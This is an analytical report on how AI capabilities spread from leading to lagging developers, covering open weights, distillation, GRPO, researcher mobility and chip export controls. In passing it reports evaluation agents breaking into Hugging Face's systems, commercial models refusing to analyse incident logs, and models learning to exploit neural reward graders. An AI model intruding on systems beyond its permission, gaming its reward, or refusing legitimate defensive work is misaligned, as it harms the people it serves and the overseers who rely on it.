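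Researchers also rely heavily on Chinese models. Chinese families account for 60.5% of the open-weight choices in papers that use only one model family, according to *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026). American developers publish many models too, but VentureBeat observes that the most capable permissively licensed models come disproportionately from Chinese laboratories.

### Whom withholding delays

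Keeping weights private does not keep a capability from others forever. They may steal it, distil it, develop it themselves or download a rival's version. Commey models how long this takes for three groups:

- Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, who actively look for a substitute.
- Opportunistic attackers, who misuse whatever is easy to get.
- Defenders, such as the many people and organisations that maintain software.

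A laboratory with a model that is useful for both attack and defence can keep control of access, give selected defenders a copy before publishing the weights, publish immediately with safeguards, or publish immediately with few restrictions.

Under controlled access, adversaries and defenders each find an adequate substitute at a constant rate, λ per year. Their average wait is 1/λ years, and the chance that they are still without one after t years is e^(−λt). If a group has several routes, such as theft and distillation, their rates add up. Immediate publication gives everyone the model on the first day, so by year t it has added this much to a group's expected capability:

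added capability = q × e^(−λt)

Here q is how useful the model is to that group. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which imply average waits for a substitute of about 13 and 17 months. After a year, the adversaries have a 39% chance of still lacking one and the defenders 50%. If the model is equally useful to both groups, publishing it adds more to the defenders' capability, because they would wait longer for a substitute if it were withheld.

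Opportunistic attackers do little searching, so their rate is close to zero and publication gives them nearly the full benefit. Withholding delays those with the fewest alternatives, including both amateur criminals and volunteer programmers. Publication can also help adversaries more than defenders. With rates of 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, it adds 3.7 times as much to the adversaries' capability as to the defenders'.

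An early copy helps defenders only if they put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the laboratory publishes the weights. If defenders need five months on average, and adversaries find substitutes at Commey's illustrative rate, a one-year head start works about 70% of the time. If defenders need two years on average and adversaries need three months, the same head start works 11% of the time.

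Commey compares the four policies by adding up the benefits of access, the harm from misuse and the harm from being unable to recall the weights. Publication with safeguards comes out best in 44% of 2,048 combinations of assumptions, early access for defenders in 31%, controlled access in 18% and publication with few restrictions in 7%. These percentages are shares of the combinations tested, not probabilities. Controlled access comes out best in 8% of combinations with a narrower range of assumptions and 32% with a wider one, and nobody has measured the assumed rates for any real model.

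The model also leaves out common shocks, which are events that affect several groups at once. The publication of Kimi K3 was one, because attackers and defenders could download it on the same day. If such releases account for 0.5 of each group's rate in the main example, the average waits don't change, so the conclusion about which groups withholding delays still holds. But the chance that attackers get a substitute before defenders falls from 58% to 39%. In Commey's calculations, harm is greatest when only attackers have the capability, so ignoring common shocks makes controlled access look worse than it should.

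Access is also all or nothing in the model, but real substitutes are often good at some tasks and poor at others. Adversaries and defenders in the model search independently, so neither group learns from the other or competes with it for chips.

### Arguments over open release

Supporters of open release argue that it increases competition. Companies can adapt a model, keep their data on their own machines and avoid depending on one supplier. Meta has claimed that running Llama 3.1 405B on a company's own hardware costs about half as much as using OpenAI's GPT-4o, though it acknowledges that it benefits from wide use of Llama. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Kimi's weights and priced it at $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, a sixteenth of what Anthropic charges for Fable 5.2. Composer is a specialised coding model and doesn't replace Fable for everything, but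 Cursor would have found it much harder to offer a rival at that price without Kimi's weights.

Open models also let security researchers do work that commercial providers block. In July 2026, AI agents from an OpenAI evaluation broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the agents with commercial models, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the job with GLM-5.2 on their own servers, which also kept the evidence in-house. One incident can't show how often this happens, and Hugging Face did not name the providers. Commey suggests that providers could instead approve emergency access for identified responders, or responders could keep a private copy of a vetted model.

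With published weights, poorer countries can use and adapt AI without a foreign company's continuing permission. China's 2025 plan for global AI governance promotes open-source communities and training in the Global South. But few institutions there could assemble the 64 accelerators that Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3. The smaller gpt-oss model needs only 16 gigabytes of memory, so published weights are most practical for these countries when the models are small, though small models are generally less capable.

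The main argument against release is that nobody can recall the weights. If a company discovers a dangerous ability in a model behind its API, it can restrict or withdraw the model, but once it has published the weights, it can correct only its own copy.

Users can also remove the safeguards from published weights. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) finds that 57% of the models altered this way and shared on Hugging Face started from Western models and 38% from Chinese ones. Safeguards may still deter people who lack the skill or patience to remove them. Commey assumes that safeguards prevent 62% of opportunistic misuse and make defensive work 13% less effective, but these values are illustrative too.

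Both objections are strongest when a model can do something dangerous that no published model can. If a follower's model is no better than the latest Qwen or Kimi, withholding it would hardly delay an attacker, who could download one of those instead.

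## Ideas carried by papers, people and products

A developer that withholds its model's weights can still reveal the method behind them. Its researchers may publish the method or take it to a new employer, and rivals may work it out from the product. None of this requires a purchase, so there are no sales records to trace, unlike with chips.

### From OpenAI's PPO to DeepSeek's GRPO

In 2017, OpenAI researchers published proximal policy optimization (PPO), a general method for reinforcement learning. In 2022 they described using it to train InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions, and PPO became widely used for language models. DeepSeek researchers published GRPO, a variant that needs less computation, in February 2024. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains how they used it to train R1. DeepSeek's best-known model therefore built on a frontier rival's method, without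 any deal between the two companies.

PPO needs a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict from a half-finished answer how much reward the whole answer will earn. This takes a lot of memory and computation. GRPO does without the second model. It has the first one answer the same question several times and scores each answer against the others:

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

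Here r is the answer's reward, and A determines how strongly training encourages or discourages answers like it. Suppose the model writes 16 answers, of which four are right and get a reward of 1, while the rest get 0. Each right answer then has an A of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one answer is right, its A is 3.87. If all 16 are wrong, they all get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from that question.

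A follower therefore needs a fairly good model before GRPO is much use to it. Before any reinforcement learning, DeepSeek's model solved 15.6% of the problems on AIME, a difficult American school mathematics exam. If it had the same chance of solving each training problem, about 93% of its groups of 16 answers would contain at least one correct answer. The true share was probably lower, because some problems are much harder than others. A developer with a much weaker model could read the same paper and gain far less, which is another example of absorptive capacity.

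### What o1 revealed

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024 in *Learning to reason with LLMs*. Rivals learned from it that reinforcement learning could teach a model to reason at length, break problems into steps and correct its own mistakes. They also learned that results kept improving with more training and more computation per answer. OpenAI published test scores and several examples of the model's reasoning.

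OpenAI did not publish o1's training algorithm, the training problems or the rules for rewarding answers. It listed "competitive advantage" among its reasons for showing customers only a summary of the model's reasoning. API customers still paid for the hidden text, as the programmer Simon Willison complained in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, so they could tell from their bills roughly how much the model had written.

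Just knowing which approach works can save a follower a lot of time. Suppose it has five ideas for improving a model's reasoning, only one of which works, and each takes a month to test. It will need three months on average to find the right one. If it learns from a rival's announcement which one to try, it needs one month.

An announcement like this also gives a follower a reason to persist. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the experimental model that preceded R1, for 10,400 steps. After step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length, and the model's performance jumped. A developer that wasn't sure long reasoning worked might have stopped before then.

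### What DeepSeek worked out and published

DeepSeek had published its reinforcement learning algorithm, GRPO, seven months before o1 appeared, so it didn't need OpenAI's announcement to find one. But it still had to decide what to reward. It rewarded mathematical answers that matched the known answer and code that passed tests. It gave a second reward for keeping the reasoning separate from the answer. It avoided using another neural network to grade the reasoning, because models learn to exploit such graders' flaws during long training.

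With these simple rewards and no worked solutions to imitate, R1-Zero wrote about 5.3 million answers during training. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore began training R1 on a few thousand readable examples. The version trained on these scored only 59.0%, and reinforcement learning then raised its score to 74.0%.

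DeepSeek next had the model write many more solutions, kept the best and mixed them with other material. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1, puts this set at about 800,000 examples. After training on it and a final round of reinforcement learning, R1 had results close to those OpenAI had announced for o1 four months earlier:

| Test | o1, as announced | R1 |
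|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one attempt per problem | 74.4% | 79.8% |
| Codeforces programming contests, rating | 1,673 | 2,029 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 77.3% | 71.5% |

Each company ran its own tests, so small differences mean little. Four months is still very fast compared with other technologies. WIPO finds that in 2020 patents received their first citation from abroad after just under two years on average, down from 2.8 years in the early 1970s.

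How much of this speed DeepSeek owed to OpenAI is hard to say. The announcement may have persuaded the company to commit more compute to a method it already had. DeepSeek may also have benefited from OpenAI's products in a way that neither company controlled. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the web pages used to train the underlying model included a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models. They say that DeepSeek did not add such answers deliberately in the last phase of pretraining. (OpenAI's allegation that DeepSeek also collected outputs directly is a separate matter.)

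The R1 paper gave other developers much more usable detail than o1's announcement had. It described each stage of training, with settings such as the learning rate and the number of answers per question. It also reported problems that other teams would otherwise have had to discover themselves. For example, DeepSeek used a neural network to score the helpfulness of general answers, but only in the last 400 of the final round's 1,700 steps, because the model learned to exploit it when trained for longer. DeepSeek also published R1's weights, along with smaller models trained on its reasoning. The paper and the models were equally available to leading and lagging developers.

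### Researchers who move

A paper leaves out much of what its authors know, including most of their failed experiments. Other developers can get that knowledge by hiring the authors. The list of nearly 200 contributors to R1 marks five as having left DeepSeek. Even one person can matter a great deal. The same list credits one researcher, Junxiao Song, with proposing GRPO and introducing the rule-based rewards for mathematics.

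Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, have traced the careers of DeepSeek's authors. Their June 2026 study, *Update: DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition*, covers 356 people who wrote the company's seven main papers. They found affiliations for 271 of them:

- 145 (53.5%) had spent their entire recorded careers at Chinese institutions.
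- 80 (30%) had been at an American institution at some point. This group averaged 4,108 citations each, more than any other, and most of its members now work in China.

DeepSeek researchers who went to the United States often stayed only briefly. The 2025 edition of the Hoover Institution's *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, by Zegart and Johnston, counted 49 researchers with American ties among the 201 whose careers it could trace at the time. Of those 49, 63% had spent just one year in the country, so only about 18 had stayed longer.

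Experience abroad seems to be more common at the centre of DeepSeek. Of the 31 people who are named on all seven papers, only ten, about a third, are known to have spent their whole careers in China, compared with more than half of the wider group. However, the records for some of the other 21 may be incomplete.

In the 2026 study, 70.3% of the authors who had moved between countries ended up in China. This figure doesn't measure how many Chinese researchers return home after working in America, because Johnston and Zegart started from a Chinese company's papers. Someone who trained at Stanford and then joined Google would not be in the sample. They also found that people who had spent longer in the United States were no more likely to stay, but only 13 had been there for five years or more.

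An affiliation also shows where someone worked, but not what they learned there. A researcher who spends a year at an American university learns how to do good research and whom to ask for help, but is unlikely to learn OpenAI's unpublished methods. These studies are therefore better evidence about how well followers can use outside knowledge than about whether particular secrets leaked. They also show that a follower can recruit most of its researchers at home.

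### The theft of Google's trade secrets

Linwei Ding, a software engineer, joined Google in 2019. Prosecutors said he began stealing its confidential documents in 2022, while a Chinese start-up was trying to recruit him. The documents covered Google's own AI chips, its GPU systems and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage.

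In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions. He found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft convictions stood, and in September Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months minus one day. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that Chhabria considered the standard range of zero to six months too lenient. The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage convictions, and Ding is appealing the remaining convictions.

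The State Department then sanctioned Ding's company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, along with the Chinese start-up investor MiraclePlus and three of MiraclePlus's affiliates. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reports that Zhisuan was developing software to help train AI models, and that MiraclePlus denies investing in it. According to the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), the State Department says Ding claimed his company could replicate Google's AI infrastructure. China's commerce ministry replied that the country's progress in AI has nothing to do with stolen secrets.

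The convictions establish that Ding took the documents, but not that any developer used them to build a better model. Founders often exaggerate to attract investors, so Ding's claim is weak evidence of what Zhisuan could do. None of the five companies is a leading model developer. Even with complete plans of Google's system, a follower would still need thousands of chips, as well as engineers who could make them work together. The case also can't show how common such thefts are, since successful ones may never be discovered.

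### What happened when the United States scrutinised ties with China

The American government has also tried to prevent such losses by investigating researchers with Chinese connections. The Justice Department's China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage, ran from November 2018 to February 2022, according to *Evolving landscape of US-China science collaboration* (2023).

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, estimated how the wider tension between the United States and China affected scientists in the United States. They matched 6,926 scientists who had written at least three papers with Chinese colleagues between 2009 and 2013 to 13,685 similar scientists whose foreign co-authors all came from other countries. The two groups looked alike before 2019, so any later difference between them is some evidence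 of the tension's effect.

The scientists with Chinese co-authors later received 17.5% less federal research money a year than the comparison group. By the end of 2021, 8% of them had stopped publishing, compared with 5% of the others. Other papers cited their work less than before, and they moved further from their usual subjects. Li and colleagues also split the fields into two groups by how many scientists had stopped publishing. Changing subject protected part of the scientists' funding in the fields where fewer had stopped, but in the other fields, which included digital hardware, those who changed subject lost even more.

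Because both groups worked in the United States, the comparison removes the effects of events that affected them equally. But the pandemic probably disrupted work with China more than work with other countries, and Li and colleagues can't fully separate its effect from that of politics. Their sample covers all of science and engineering, so the effect on AI researchers may be larger or smaller.

Joint publications fell as well. *Changes in co-publication patterns* (2022) finds that collaboration between China and the United States began to decline in 2019, before the pandemic, and dropped sharply in 2021. China's collaboration with the European Union fell less. The timing suggests politics played a part, although the study doesn't test the causes of the decline.

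Such scrutiny can also spread knowledge by driving people away. *Caught in the Crossfire* (2022) reports that most scientists of Chinese origin in the United States felt a chilling effect from the China Initiative, and that the initiative encouraged some leading researchers to leave. Any who moved to China took their expertise with them. These studies show substantial harm to American science, but none tests whether the scrutiny slowed Chinese AI developers.

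### Whether secrecy slows rivals more than the field

Frontier developers have also protected their ideas by publishing less. OpenAI described PPO in 2017 in enough detail for others to use it. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and training method, and in 2024 the company announced o1 without describing the algorithm. That is a large change, but it doesn't show how far other developers have gone.

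The large differences in developers' efficiency suggest that developers do keep some of these secrets. The o1 case suggests that secrecy protects a broad idea much less well. OpenAI had to tell customers that its new model reasoned before answering, because that was the reason to buy it. It could hide the training recipe, but DeepSeek developed its own.

Secrecy has a cost for leaders too, since they can no longer learn as much from each other. Gan's model of a follower that both researches and copies gives a rough idea of the trade-off. Keep the follower's own research at 0.2 units a month, as in the original example, and suppose that 0.3 units of the leader's progress come from other leaders' publications and disappear when everyone stops publishing:

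| Policy | Leader's monthly progress | Follower's copying rate | Steady gap | Steady lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders publish | 1.0 units | 10% | 8 units | 8 months |
| Secrecy slows copying a little | 0.7 units | 8% | 6.3 units | 8.9 months |
| Secrecy halves copying | 0.7 units | 5% | 10 units | 14.3 months |

In the second row, the lead grows by about a month in time but shrinks in capability, and both sides advance 30% more slowly than before. Secrecy widens the gap in this example only if it cuts the copying rate by more than 37.5%. Nobody has measured either effect, so the figures only illustrate how the answer depends on them.

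Leaders can reduce what they lose through secrecy by reading what followers publish. As long as DeepSeek keeps describing its methods, OpenAI can use them without sharing anything in return. University researchers and small companies lose more, because they can't afford to repeat the leaders' experiments. Secrecy is most likely to benefit a leader overall when it covers things customers never see, such as the mix of training data or a long list of failed experiments.

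## How much each channel contributes

The United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours. If compute alone determined capability, a Chinese developer with a sixteenth of the leader's compute would stand where the leader stood when it had that amount. Assuming that the compute used to train frontier models grows fivefold a year, the lag would be:

lag = ln(16) / ln(5) ≈ 1.7 years

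That is about 21 months, but Epoch AI measured an average lag of only seven months for Chinese models. Several things could account for the missing 14 months:

- Followers may copy, through distillation, published weights or other people's methods.
- Training methods improve, so a model of a given ability takes less compute each year.
- Chinese developers may put more of their compute into a few big training runs.
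- The measurements may flatter followers. Public benchmarks do, as CAISI's private tests suggest, and release dates may too. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to the lag because American companies often hold their best models back.

The result also depends heavily on the ratio of 16. Epoch's older estimate of each country's share of AI supercomputers implies a ratio of five, which would make the lag exactly one year.

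### Better methods

A follower that trains a model today can use today's methods. Anson Ho and others estimated in 2024 that the pretraining compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. If the leader and follower get these improvements at the same time, the frontier's effective compute grows 5 × 3 = 15-fold a year, and the lag falls to ln(16) / ln(15) years, or about 12 months.

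If the follower learned each new method a year late, it would be a third as efficient as the leader and would lag by 17 months. Learning other people's methods promptly therefore shortens the lag by up to five months in this example, and by less if the follower would have invented some of them itself.

Better methods don't remove the leader's advantage. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes an access effect, which lets more developers afford a given capability, from a performance effect, which lets every developer, including the leader, get more out of its compute.

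Suppose training a model with a certain capability takes 16 units of compute, and the leader has 16 units while the follower has one. Once training methods are 16 times as efficient, the follower can train a model with that capability using its single unit. By then the leader can train a model that would have taken 256 units at the start, so it still has 16 times as much effective compute as the follower.

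Some methods favour the leader. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* finds that some advances help only at large scale, and that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduces the compute needed at that scale by a factor of 10 to 50.

### From national compute to a single training run

No single training run uses a country's whole stock of chips, because many companies share it and each divides its part between experiments, final training runs and serving customers. Sources also describe the 16-fold ratio differently. 80,000 Hours applies it to the two countries, while ChinaTalk applies it to their leading laboratories and includes chips that the Chinese laboratories rent abroad.

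Suppose America has 1,600 units of compute and China has 100, and the leading developer in each country controls a fifth of the total. If the American developer puts 5% of its compute into a final training run and the Chinese developer puts in 20%, the American run uses 16 units and the Chinese run uses four. That is a fourfold gap, compared with a sixteenfold gap in total compute. With threefold annual improvements in methods, the lag would be six months even without distillation, which is roughly the lag Epoch measured.

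But if China's leading developer had only a tenth of the country's chips, the ratio would be eight and the lag would be nine months. Few developers publish the figures needed to tell which case is right. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, so they may need less compute to serve customers, but they also have less money to buy compute.

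Comparing two actual training runs avoids the need for national totals. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Its guess, which it calls speculative, is that OpenAI's o1 took ten times as many. At 15-fold annual growth, a tenfold difference would mean a lag of ten months, but R1 came out only four months after o1. If the guess about o1 is right, other factors must explain the six-month difference.

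### Splitting performance into its causes

For *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson at MIT collected data on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, and fitted this equation:

ln[y / (1 − y)] = β₀ + β log₁₀ C + δ + ν + ε

Here y is a model's score, corrected for guessing, and C is its training compute. The term δ captures progress shared by all developers in a given period, ν is the effect specific to the developer, and ε is the residual. The estimate of β is 0.79, and dividing an effect by β converts it into an equivalent amount of compute. Between the first and last periods, δ rose by 0.69, which gives the 7.5-fold gain from shared progress (10^(0.69 / 0.79) ≈ 7.5).

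Differences in compute explain 32% of the variation across all models, and 47% remains unexplained. Compute matters much more among the best-scoring models. Between Meta's Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which had the best scores in the first and last periods, the left side of the equation rose by 2.5. Compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the change of developer 0.3, but GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's standards, which subtracted 1.3.

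The breakdown is different for small models. Nvidia's Minitron 4B scored slightly higher than Google's earlier Flan-UL2 with a fiftieth of the compute. Shared progress and developers' own techniques contributed about equally to this reduction.

The frontier comparison probably exaggerates the role of compute. It implies that compute grew 5,000-fold in less than two years, far more than fivefold annual growth would produce, partly because it starts from Llama 2 although the stronger GPT-4 was already on sale. It also relies on an outside website's estimate of GPT-4.5's compute. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without that website's figures and still found compute to be the main cause.

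No term in the equation corresponds to a channel of diffusion. Training on a stronger model's answers counts as part of the developer's own technique, or as shared progress if many developers do it. Published weights count as compute, because the equation credits a model built on a downloaded base with the compute that the base's original developer used. This affects most of the sample, because most of the data came from a leaderboard where 770 of the models derive from 211 bases.

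The estimates for individual companies are also too imprecise to show who is more efficient. DeepSeek is estimated to be 2.3 times as efficient as a small developer, with a 95% range of 0.6 to 8, and OpenAI about ten times as efficient, with a range of 0.2 to more than 500. These ranges treat β as exact. The main analysis leaves out reasoning models such as o1, so it provides little evidence about the period when distillation became most controversial.

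### The falling cost of catching up

Another approach is to ask how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models and benchmarks on a common scale and treated capability as:

capability = k × log(compute) + b

They estimated k from 12 of Meta's Llama models, which differ in size but use similar methods, so changes in b over time measure improvements in methods. They excluded models they knew were distilled, because the compute behind a distilled model includes some of its teacher's. As they acknowledge, developers often don't disclose whether they used distillation, so the estimate probably still includes some copying. In an appendix, they measured the fall in compute directly and found annual reductions of twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold.

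The governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from AI, used much the same direct method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each level on the Artificial Analysis index, the team listed the models that reached that level with less compute than any before them, and drew a line through them. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold on a weighted average. The team's overall estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to 200-fold.

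With a sixteenth of the leader's compute, which also grows fivefold a year, these rates imply the following lags:

| Annual fall in the compute needed | Source of the rate | Implied lag |
|---|---|---|
| None | Compute alone | 21 months |
| 3-fold | 2024 estimate for pretraining | 12 months |
| 10-fold | Ho and colleagues' direct estimate | 9 months |
| 20-fold | MIRI's overall estimate | 7 months |
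| 60-fold | MIRI's weighted average | 6 months |

MIRI's rates match the measured lag well, but this is not independent confirmation, because the rates are based partly on followers' releases, which already reflect their success at catching up. MIRI also deliberately includes distilled models, because it expects that developers will normally use existing models to build new ones. The table therefore shows that catch-up efficiency is large enough to explain the lag, but not how much of that efficiency comes from copying.

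Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, objected that two unusually inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, drove MIRI's result. Removing them lowered the weighted average only from 57-fold to 44-fold and left the median at 16-fold, and Shah withdrew the objection. He still thinks the method overstates progress, because newer models are better tuned to benchmarks and reasoning models use more compute per answer, which training figures leave out. When the two sides exchanged forecasts for the following year, Shah's implied a 13-fold fall and MIRI's a 20-fold one.

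As a check, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* compares two Alibaba models. The newer one came out seven and a half months later, used about a tenth of the compute and performed better. A developer can evidently improve this much on its own earlier models, so a rapid fall in the compute needed for a given capability is not by itself a sign of diffusion.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds that much of what people call algorithmic progress may come from better training data. If some of that data comes from stronger models, the efficiency and copying channels partly overlap.

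### Estimates for distillation

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has made the most explicit estimate. According to ChinaTalk, IFP calculates that a 16-fold compute advantage should give American laboratories a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation reduces that lead by about 6.5 months. IFP based the distillation estimate partly on DeepSeek's experiments in training smaller models on R1's answers. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* quotes Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, who similarly thinks the gap could almost double without distillation.

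If distillation multiplies a follower's effective compute by k, it closes ln(k) / ln(16) of the gap. IFP's estimate that distillation closes half the gap therefore implies that k is 4. Doubling effective compute would close a quarter of the gap, and a sixfold increase would close 65%.

Epoch AI's evidence is consistent with a value of around four but doesn't establish it. Distilling R1 into Alibaba's Qwen models was equivalent to increasing pretraining compute several-fold on graduate science questions, and by a factor of hundreds or more on mathematics. Olmo 3 beat comparable open models with a sixth of the training text, but distillation was only one part of its training method, so Epoch treats sixfold as an upper limit on distillation's contribution in that case. Epoch guesses that distillation provides a several-fold gain overall, probably less than tenfold.

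IFP's two figures imply a lag of 6.5 months, almost exactly what Epoch measured, which leaves nothing for concentrated training runs, hired researchers or benchmark tuning to explain. If any of those helped followers, distillation must have contributed less, or the lead from compute alone must be longer than 13 months. Adding ChinaTalk's two months for unreleased models to the lag would also leave less to explain.

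ChinaTalk nevertheless suspects that copying as a whole is worth more than 6.5 months. Frontier developers pay high prices for new datasets and practice environments for reinforcement learning. Suppliers often sell these to others months later for much less, so a follower can save money by waiting.

These estimates measure a different quantity from Gan's 81%. Gan's figure is the share of a follower's initial monthly progress that comes from copying, while IFP's estimate of one half is a share of the lead that compute would otherwise produce.

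### Why the shares don't add up

What one channel contributes depends on the others, so the months each one saves can't simply be added up, as they could if each channel multiplied a follower's effective compute by a fixed amount. Distilled answers, for example, are useless without chips to train a model on them. When DeepSeek trained Qwen models on R1's answers, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 62% on graduate science questions and the 1.5-billion-parameter one scored 34%. This shows that good answers can't make up for a model that is too small, but it doesn't measure how the channels interact, because the smaller model would have done worse even without the answers.

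Suppose distilled data multiplies effective compute by four for a well-equipped follower, but only by two for one with a fifth of the chips. At 15-fold annual growth, the follower's lag shrinks by these amounts, compared with having few chips and no distilled data:

| Chips | Without distilled data | With distilled data |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth | 0 months | 3.1 months |
| All | 7.1 months | 13.3 months |

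Removing the distilled data reduces the full 13.3 months by 6.1, and separately removing four-fifths of the chips reduces it by 10.2. Those reductions add up to 16.3 months, which is more than the two channels contribute together. The MIT team handles such overlaps with a Shapley decomposition, which averages each channel's contribution over every order in which the channels could be added. It assigns 8.7 months to chips and 4.6 to distilled data. These add up to 13.3, but neither is the number of months the follower would lose without that channel.

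One channel can also substitute for another. A former ByteDance researcher quoted in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* said that shortages of chips and good data had led some Chinese laboratories to distil Claude instead of building their own training infrastructure. If a follower that lost access to Claude could recover half of its fourfold gain by other means, the loss would set it back three months instead of six.

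Estimates of each channel's contribution also depend on when the study is done. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which a leader jumps ahead with a new kind of model and others work out how it did so. A study done just after a jump would probably show a larger contribution from compute and private methods than one done a year later.

### Data that could separate the channels

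A regression that fits benchmark scores well may still mislead, as Keller's random trade shares showed, so each contribution needs its own comparison:

| Contribution | Comparison that would measure it |
|---|---|
| Chips | Each developer's compute, including rentals, divided into experiments, final runs and serving |
| Model outputs | The same base model trained with and without a stronger model's answers, at several sizes |
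| Published weights | One developer's results from a downloaded base and from a base it trained itself |
| Ideas | The date each developer adopted a method, and how much worse its models are without it |
| Flattering tests | Old and new models' scores on private tests that stay the same |

Developers could run most of these comparisons, but they have little reason to publish the results. Outsiders may learn more from recent changes in access. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%. ByteDance would make a useful comparison, because its founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned its AI laboratory from distilling other companies' models. If the laboratories accused of distilling Claude now fall further behind while ByteDance doesn't, that would be evidence that Claude's outputs had been helping them.

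The United States restricted chip rentals only weeks later. ByteDance probably rents more capacity abroad than most of the other laboratories, so the new rule could slow it and hide the effect of the lost outputs. Tom's Hardware cites a report that Zhipu has already delayed models for lack of chips, and notes that Artificial Analysis changed its index during the same weeks. Researchers would need to know how much rented compute each laboratory lost and when, and to test each laboratory's models on an unchanged set of questions, to separate these effects.

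## Which channels export controls can block

The November rule on rented chips shows the US government trying to close one route to followers. How well an export control works depends largely on five things:

- whether the item is physical, so that somebody has to move it
- whether only a few companies can supply it
- whether officials can see the transfers
- whether the law clearly covers them
- whether the follower lacks a substitute that is nearly as good

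| What the follower gets | Physical item | Few suppliers | Visible transfers | Clear legal basis | No near substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips it buys | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Mostly |
| Chips it rents abroad | Yes, but they stay where they are | No | To the operator | Disputed | Mostly |
| Outputs of a leader's model | No | Yes | Partly, to the seller | Disputed | No |
| A leader's unpublished weights | No | Yes | To the leader, unless stolen | Fairly clear, but no current rule | Mostly |
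| Published weights | No | No | No | No | No |
| Papers and products | No | No | No | No | Varies |
| Unpublished know-how | No | Yes | Rarely | Partly | Varies |

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security used similar reasoning in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It chose to control large clusters of chips and the weights of the most advanced closed models because developers often publish their models' basic designs and code, or others can work them out more easily than they could train new weights.

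### What chip controls have achieved

Chips come closest to passing every test. Nvidia and a few other companies design the best ones, and American rules still apply to a chip after it leaves the country. Holland & Knight notes that foreign companies can't avoid the November rule by building the chips into their own equipment, no matter how small a part of the product the chips are.

Lagging developers' efforts to get around the controls are good evidence that the controls constrain them. Chinese companies asked for 3.4 million chips in six months and rented capacity across Southeast Asia, which they probably wouldn't have done if Huawei's chips had been good enough. Zhipu's reported delay of models for lack of chips is further evidence. Chinese developers are only about seven months behind after four years of controls, but nobody knows how far behind they would be without them.

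A rough calculation shows how much substitute chips matter. Suppose effective compute at the frontier grows 15-fold a year, and an export control halves a follower's chips. The follower's lag grows by ln(2) / ln(15) years, or about three months. If Chinese chips replace half of what the follower lost, the lag grows by about five weeks.

Export controls can also encourage Chinese substitutes, because developers that can't buy from Nvidia turn to Huawei. Chinese purchases of chipmaking equipment rose 66% between 2022 and 2024, which fits this account, but the controls can't explain the whole increase because China already wanted its own chip industry and demand for AI chips was rising everywhere. Chinese output of AI chips remained far below American purchases. So far, substitution seems to have reduced the effect of the controls without cancelling it.

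The cost to suppliers is easier to study. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compared American companies whose Chinese customers came under export controls with other suppliers. The affected companies became more likely to drop Chinese customers, including some that the controls didn't cover. The paper found no evidence that the trade moved to the United States or friendly countries. The affected companies lost about $130 billion in market value, and their profits, employment and bank borrowing fell.

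That study covers many technologies besides AI chips, and a fall in share prices partly reflects what investors fear will happen. The study also measures the harm to sellers, not the delay to buyers. An equivalent study of lagging developers would compare Chinese developers that lost access to chips with similar ones that didn't, but there are few such developers and most came under the controls at the same time.

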